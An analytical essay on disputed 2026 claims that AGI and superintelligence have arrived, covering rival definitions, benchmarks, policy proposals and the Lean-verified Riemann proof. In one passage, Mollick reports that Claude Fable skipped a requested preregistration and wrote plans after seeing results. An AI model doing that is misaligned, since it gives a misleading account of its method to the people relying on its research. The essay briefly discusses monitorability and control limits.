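In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praises Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could run. He agrees with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI is still unsettled, but he doesn't propose a test of his own.

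He came closest to giving a reason when he discussed Astra's use of computers. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he singled out its ability to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at "superhuman speed". On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra was much faster but only modestly more reliable. It still failed about a quarter of the tasks, though comparing it with an office worker would require a human score on the same tasks.

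### Jensen Huang's two announcements

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He gave no definition either. According to Fortune (2026), he said the model was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. He also promised 400,000 more chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

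Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, used the remark to illustrate how little agreement there is about the term. Huang based the March claim on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived in September. Huang had also called the term effectively meaningless shortly before praising Astra, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

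Huang profits if people believe that his chips produce AGI. Fortune reports that one cryptocurrency executive nevertheless called him the "most credible referee", while the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang's claim could still be true, but because of this incentive it needs support beyond his word, and he offered none.

### How the critics answered

The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, many of which are older than language models. The Wozniak Coffee Test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Robot Student Test requires it to earn a university degree, and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do ordinary jobs. The AGI Society stresses that none of these tests is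 generally accepted.

The society cites evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra on both the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. A newer model may not repeat those results, especially since GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test depended on its human persona.

OpenAI's self-reported scores for Astra vary widely. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can say which of these results should count most.

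Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent", criticises Marcus for answering Huang with the ten much harder tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage instead of the psychometric definition he helped write. Changing standards like this makes critics look as arbitrary as the people they criticise. The change probably didn't affect the verdict, since Astra would very likely fall short of 100% on the psychometric definition as well.

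Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, since even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra made mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, a later collection of easy questions. But the human raters made more mistakes on the exam than the model did, so a few silly errors don't distinguish machines from people. Walsh's standard is also unusually strict, because he was asking whether Astra has matched "all human cognitive capabilities".

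Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also rejects the claim that Astra is AGI, but because she thinks no definition is stable enough to support it. She describes AGI as having a "philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She persuasively criticises the Charter for considering only economically valuable work, which leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement unless somebody pays for them. But the lack of a stable definition would also prevent anyone from showing that Astra isn't AGI, so her argument supports withholding a verdict rather than rejecting the claim.

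According to Live Science, outside evaluators also complain that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. This complaint applies less well to Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, since the harness contained no strategy for the games. ARC Prize called the model a "noticeable step-function change", but not AGI.

Even OpenAI's leaders disagree on how seriously to take the term AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, recently called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

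### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Unlike Brockman and Huang, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, started with a definition. In the November 2026 aissue of his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI that is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer. He admitted that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. He then gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, a series of hard assignments.

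One was a tiny keyboard with a few coloured lights, a knob and a joystick. He wanted to use it as a game console but could find no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, figured out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

Mollick then asked for a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell people who sell equipment to towns about upcoming park and water projects before the bidding opened. For the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Fable estimated a 20–40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the experiment before any customer paid, partly because he worried that the service would take money without delivering enough. The trial therefore tested Fable's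 ability to plan a business but not to run one.

For a third assignment, Fable rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of the 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable's explanation of why a poem's rhythm mattered also left out what Auden had written about the poem. Fable found none of these problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick complained.

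For the research assignment, Fable chose its own question, whether cheap registration leads to more real businesses. It found that new registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no matching change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little.

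Mollick spent less than an hour on this work, and he considers it clever and its topic important. But the paper is 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked Fable to preregister the study, or publicly commit to a method before seeing the results. Fable did not, and it wrote some of the plans when it already had earlier results. No human has fully checked the findings.

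His verdict is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He says the weaknesses are now lapses of taste and judgement, which are harder to describe than the simple errors or hallucinations seen before.

Mollick ran these trials himself, usually with a single attempt at each task, and he chose the tasks and judged the results knowing that an AI had produced them. His judgement deserves the most weight in entrepreneurship and academic research, because he works in both. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced Fable's business plan, and he rates its paper above what he expects from second-year PhD students. His definition requires the level of most experts rather than students, so "almost" is about right, and perhaps slightly generous for those two fields.

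The trials also show why the judgement is difficult. Someone who read only Fable's finished paper might admire it and never notice the missing preregistration, and a benchmark that scored only the final result would not detect it either.

### One claim, five kinds of definition

Brockman, Huang and Mollick each made a different claim. In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* took a single claim and held it against several kinds of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. J. E. Aguilera Briones, who wrote the paper, sorted definitions by what they count as an achievement:

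| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance than people at a set of tasks | Popular uses of "human-level" | Yes |
| Replacing paid work | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| A place on a scale of capability | Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | No |
| A profile of mental abilities | The psychometric definition | No |
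| Efficient learning of new skills | Chollet's definition | No |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a useful category | Rejection of the term | No verdict |

The claim is weaker than it sounds. The psychometric definition also compares AI with a "well-educated adult", but it requires full marks for all ten abilities. The claim replaces "all" with "many", so a system could qualify through its best subjects alone.

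Aguilera Briones also rated how well each kind of definition could settle a public dispute. The five criteria were whether the definition leads to a test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies a comparison group, and has a threshold that stays the same over time. The definition under which the claim held did badly, with a middling mark for testability and low marks for breadth, autonomy and comparison group. Its threshold can also move, because anyone can change the list of tasks after seeing the results.

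Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so others might score them differently. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The answer for efficient learning relied on the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, and frontier systems now solve nearly all of those puzzles. The claim still wouldn't pass under Chollet's definition, because outperforming an adult at many tasks doesn't show how efficiently a system learned them. But a new claim based on ARC-AGI-3 would be much harder to dismiss.

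### Whether AGI is a useful threshold

Some researchers would drop the question of whether AGI has arrived. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AGI is not a milestone. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as firms and institutions learn to use it, so no sudden effect would follow when a system passed some level of ability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, objects to the word "general". He regards human intelligence as highly specialised, which would make it a poor model of generality.

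The events of September fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Two of the industry's most powerful people announced AGI, but this gave accountants and nurses no immediate reason to do anything differently. TechRadar makes the same point about users, arguing that an AI doctor has to diagnose the illness and suggest a treatment but doesn't need to understand the universe.

Governments and companies still need thresholds, because they have to decide in advance when a rule applies or a payment falls due. Aguilera Briones points out that the right threshold depends on its purpose. A warning threshold should be low, since a false alarm does less harm than a disaster nobody prepared for. A threshold in a contract has to be exact, and neither side should be able to move it. A forecasting threshold should track something people can measure every year. A single definition of AGI seems unlikely to serve all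 three purposes.

A threshold can also trigger action without mentioning AGI. OpenAI's safety rules have a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that when OpenAI determined that Astra could reach this level, it slowed the release to add safety tests and later restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The rule names one ability, so the company knew what to do when a model came close. The Charter's promise to help a rival project that comes close to AGI isn't tied to a specific ability in this way.

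## Definitions of superintelligence and the claim that it has arrived

A definition of superintelligence has to cover almost all human mental abilities, whereas a cybersecurity threshold can cover just one. It also has to set a margin over human performance, because "super" means more than slightly better. On 22 November 2026, eleven weeks after Jensen Huang announced AGI, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. He didn't define superintelligence, but many others have.

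### Seven definitions, from loose to strict

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote the earliest well-known definition of superintelligence in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design even better ones.

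The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" popular with his 2014 book of that name. He applies it to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and describes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many very general fields.
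- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

A speed superintelligence qualifies by thinking much faster than a person, even if a person could have had every one of its ideas. At 100 times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in less than four days.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

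Companies tend to define superintelligence more vaguely. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and adds that within ten years AI might outperform experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* reports that Meta's annual report of January 2026 defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. The definition doesn't specify which tasks, which people or by how much. Meta was the only one of 515 large companies to use such language in an annual report. Nvidia, whose chief executive says AGI has arrived, hasn't mentioned AGI in any of its 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023.

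The strictest definition, from Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Shane Legg co-wrote both this paper and the earlier scale, whose top level requires only that a system outperform every individual.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Compared with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
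| Meta, 2026 | Not specified | "Human intelligence" | Any |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Most domains | Experts | "Dramatically" above AGI |
| Google DeepMind's Level 5 | Most non-physical tasks | Every individual | Any |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | Great |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significant |
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any individual, however clever | Far |
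| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks and domains | Large groups of experts | Better, and about ten times faster |

The order of the middle rows is debatable because Level 5 requires a system to beat every human, even if only slightly, while Bostrom requires a large margin but doesn't specify which humans the system must beat.

### Every person or everyone together

Suppose a system ranks tenth in the world in each of 100 fields. No single person comes close to its overall record, since nobody is that good at more than a few of them, but nine people are better than it in each field. It therefore isn't superintelligent by Good's definition, which requires a system to far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Genewein and colleagues would place a system at expert level across many fields somewhere between AGI and ASI, and they accept that it is arguably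 a form of superintelligence.

"All humans" in the Statement on Superintelligence is ambiguous in another way: it could mean each person separately or everyone working together. For example, an AI might write a better encyclopaedia article than any living historian but a worse encyclopaedia than a thousand historians working together.

Genewein and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a thought experiment. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem, using 2010 technology. A superintelligence has to do reliably better in about a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, it would have to beat 200,000 person-years of work in about one year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no system could ever outperform them.

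The margin is harder to measure. A percentile stops at 100, whether a system is slightly better than the best person or incomparably better. To show that intelligence continues beyond that point, Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical score by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which can be written as

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over every task a computer could simulate. V is how well the system does on a task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Chollet's. The score also rises without a natural break, so Genewein and colleagues see no need for a precise border between AGI and ASI.

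*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects lists of tasks because the skills one could test are endless. Its proposed standard is the ability to adapt until the system exceeds humans at any task they can do, and at useful tasks they can't. The main measure is how long the system takes to adapt. A system could meet this standard without already being better than people at everything.

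### Bills, accords and a draft treaty

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

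The second property is weak, since many people would use "AGI" for a system that only matches humans in most domains. In practice the bill avoids the problem because its testing requirement applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which a regulator can count without deciding whether a system is superintelligent.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. A rough definition is enough for a committee that studies a technology, but a regulator who can block a product's release needs a precise one.

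Donald Trump and six technology chiefs signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments depends on a definition of superintelligence, and the White House doesn't seem to have published one.

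Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington says both governments agreed to the term, but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Diplomats may find an undefined word useful because it lets two governments start talking before they agree on what the talks are about, but it would cause trouble if they later tried to ban something.

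*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with no legal force. It defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Abilities unrelated to that danger, such as writing good poetry, don't count. Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build ASI, and inspectors would enforce those limits instead of the definition.

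### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, would also require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

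They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one with the goals people intend it to have, might be so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

Altman and Brockman don't define superintelligence, but they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text. For a text of n words, it is

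perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

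OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The measure has the advantages that it reaches a ceiling more slowly than an exam does and that a company can calculate it before giving the model any tools.

Perplexity is poorly suited to defining a limit "relative to people". Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of that time predicted text better than people did. By this measure, AI passed humans years ago, long before it could finish a day's office work. A lower perplexity means that a new model predicts text better than the last one, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from the best human physicist.

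Companies would also have to use the same text, because a novel is harder to predict than a tax form. And a score for the model alone can miss improvements from later training and from the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. So perplexity might stay below an agreed limit while the finished product becomes far more capable.

For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would rely mainly on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. This seems more useful than perplexity because it directly concerns the loss of control they want to prevent. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that their post doesn't specify where the first limit is, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

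### Musk's claim and LeCun's answer

Two days after Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Musk posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and "Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI far exceeds human abilities and technology advances extremely quickly. El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk didn't identify the model or present specific evidence in the post, though he had praised the proof as a feat of superintelligence a day earlier.

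Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026) reports that in July Musk had predicted AI might exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in around five years. This is compatible with his later statement if superintelligence only has to exceed individual people. If it has to exceed everyone together, the later statement would mean that his forecast came true more than four years early, which he didn't claim.

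Yann LeCun replied the same day with two counterexamples, which NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes in full. The first is that there is still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that could drive anywhere in any conditions without human help, although companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. The second is that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

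Other users answered that the teenager has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry passengers and drive better than people. The first reply is fair, because a learner driver already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. The second doesn't refute LeCun, since a car can be safer than people on the streets it serves and still be unable to drive everywhere.

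The robots are a weaker counterexample, since the Statement on Superintelligence covers only cognitive tasks and Good's definition only intellectual ones. Driving is harder to exclude, because a computer can already control a car's steering and brakes, so the remaining difficulty is mostly perception and judgement. Office work is a more direct counterexample than either, since GPT-6 Astra still fails most of the routine office tasks on AutomationBench.

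Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as evidence that machines are becoming smarter than the best human experts. He thinks intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to surpassing people in other fields, and that machines still need specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that they also need better judgement, which Wang doesn't list.

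### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. Riemann conjectured that all of these points, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

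According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a passage from Alpöge's note that gives Claude's answer as √X for a sum of length X.

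Alpöge says he brought the problem to a promising starting point and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he warned that his description of them "might make zero sense". The work took about six weeks. His timeline begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI, so a rival company's AI may have helped indirectly.

All of this comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. But he had little reason to understate his own part in solving the most famous problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the result as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines together discover things neither could have found alone.

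### How far others have checked it

Alpöge published computer code in Lean instead of a written proof. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a fault in one is unlikely to appear in another. The kernel follows exact rules and works very differently from a language model, so the check doesn't depend on another AI's judgment.

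Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to the announced proof.

| Buzzard's question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | It is the definition that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained |
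| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people have compiled it, and all 175,187 modules pass |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two comparison tools confirm that it does |
| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | Every independent checker accepts it |

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. One day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. By comparison, when Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, twelve referees spent four years on it and were 99% sure it was correct. A computer check followed only in 2014.

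Some reports describe the result too broadly. The code also proves a generalised hypothesis, but only for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The company Axiom Math announced a further extension on 29 November. Its code compiles too, but it assumes three outside results, and somebody still has to check that these match the published theorems.

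People trust the proof more than they understand it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considers it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but wrote that no human understands it yet. That is changing quickly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, and two other written versions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* adds that AI did much of the writing and that no full, independent human review had taken place. Many newspapers repeated Alpöge's claim that a written proof would fill over 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a later post in which he admitted this was a joke.

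The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before late 2028. The delay is normal procedure and isn't evidence against the proof.

### Navier–Stokes and FrontierMath

OpenAI's main claim from September concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Under the Clay Institute's official wording of the problem, such an example counts if the force meets certain conditions. Whether a fluid can break down without any outside force is a separate question.

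An unreleased model did the work, reportedly with 10,000 AI systems in parallel at a cost of $15 million. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on similar breakdowns in certain fluid equations. According to Hindustan Times, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had urged him to remove Alpöge's name because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegation "false and inflammatory".

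Much less independent checking has been recorded than for the Riemann proof, and the Lean and Mathlib organisations have issued no comparable public certification. Caution is sensible because some of OpenAI's later machine-checked files proved the wrong statement.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a better-controlled test, though an easier one. The research organisation Epoch AI collects research-level problems for it whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model also solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

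Hardly any mathematician could solve all of these problems, because they come from many different specialities, so Astra probably beats every individual on this test. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a perfect score would only match them as a group. The Riemann proof is different because nobody had an answer to compare it with.

### What a superhuman result in one field shows

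Musk's claim is easiest to defend under Meta's definition, AI that "surpasses human intelligence", because it doesn't specify in what way. Solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years could meet that definition, but so could beating the world chess champion, which a computer did in 1997.

Google DeepMind's scale rates narrow abilities in a separate column, and the result fits better there. That column already includes superhuman systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Unlike AlphaFold, Claude can also write emails and plan a business, but the scale rates a general system by its performance at most tasks. Claude can therefore be superhuman at some mathematics and still be far below Level 5 overall.

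Good's definition requires superintelligence to surpass humans in every field, and Bostrom's and the Statement on Superintelligence's require it in nearly every field, so no result in mathematics alone could satisfy them. A single clear counterexample would rule a system out under Good's definition. The other two allow a few exceptions, but the systems of 2026 have too many, including office work, most freelance projects and original research that satisfies experts. These systems also don't meet Bostrom's definition of the speed form of superintelligence, because a fast system counts only if it can do everything a human mind can.

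Measured against the thought experiment by Genewein and colleagues, the proof looks remarkably strong for a single task. Alpöge and Claude took six weeks to prove a result that generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. But those generations weren't a coordinated team of tens of thousands, and most of the mathematicians in them were working on other problems.

The pair's success also doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Genewein and colleagues mention a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence performs virtually as well by itself as with a large group of people. If Alpöge's choice of starting point was essential, Claude doesn't meet that standard even in number theory. Researchers could test this by giving Claude other unsolved problems with and without a mathematician's guidance.

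thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work beyond mathematics and make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which would show that the process works even though the uranium isn't yet weapons-grade.

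The comparison is reasonable for programming, where a computer can also check much of the work. It is less convincing for teaching, management or fiction, which have nothing like Lean for checking answers. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035. Their mistake in mathematics is a reason to distrust confident predictions that the other fields will take decades, but it doesn't show that AI has already surpassed people in them.
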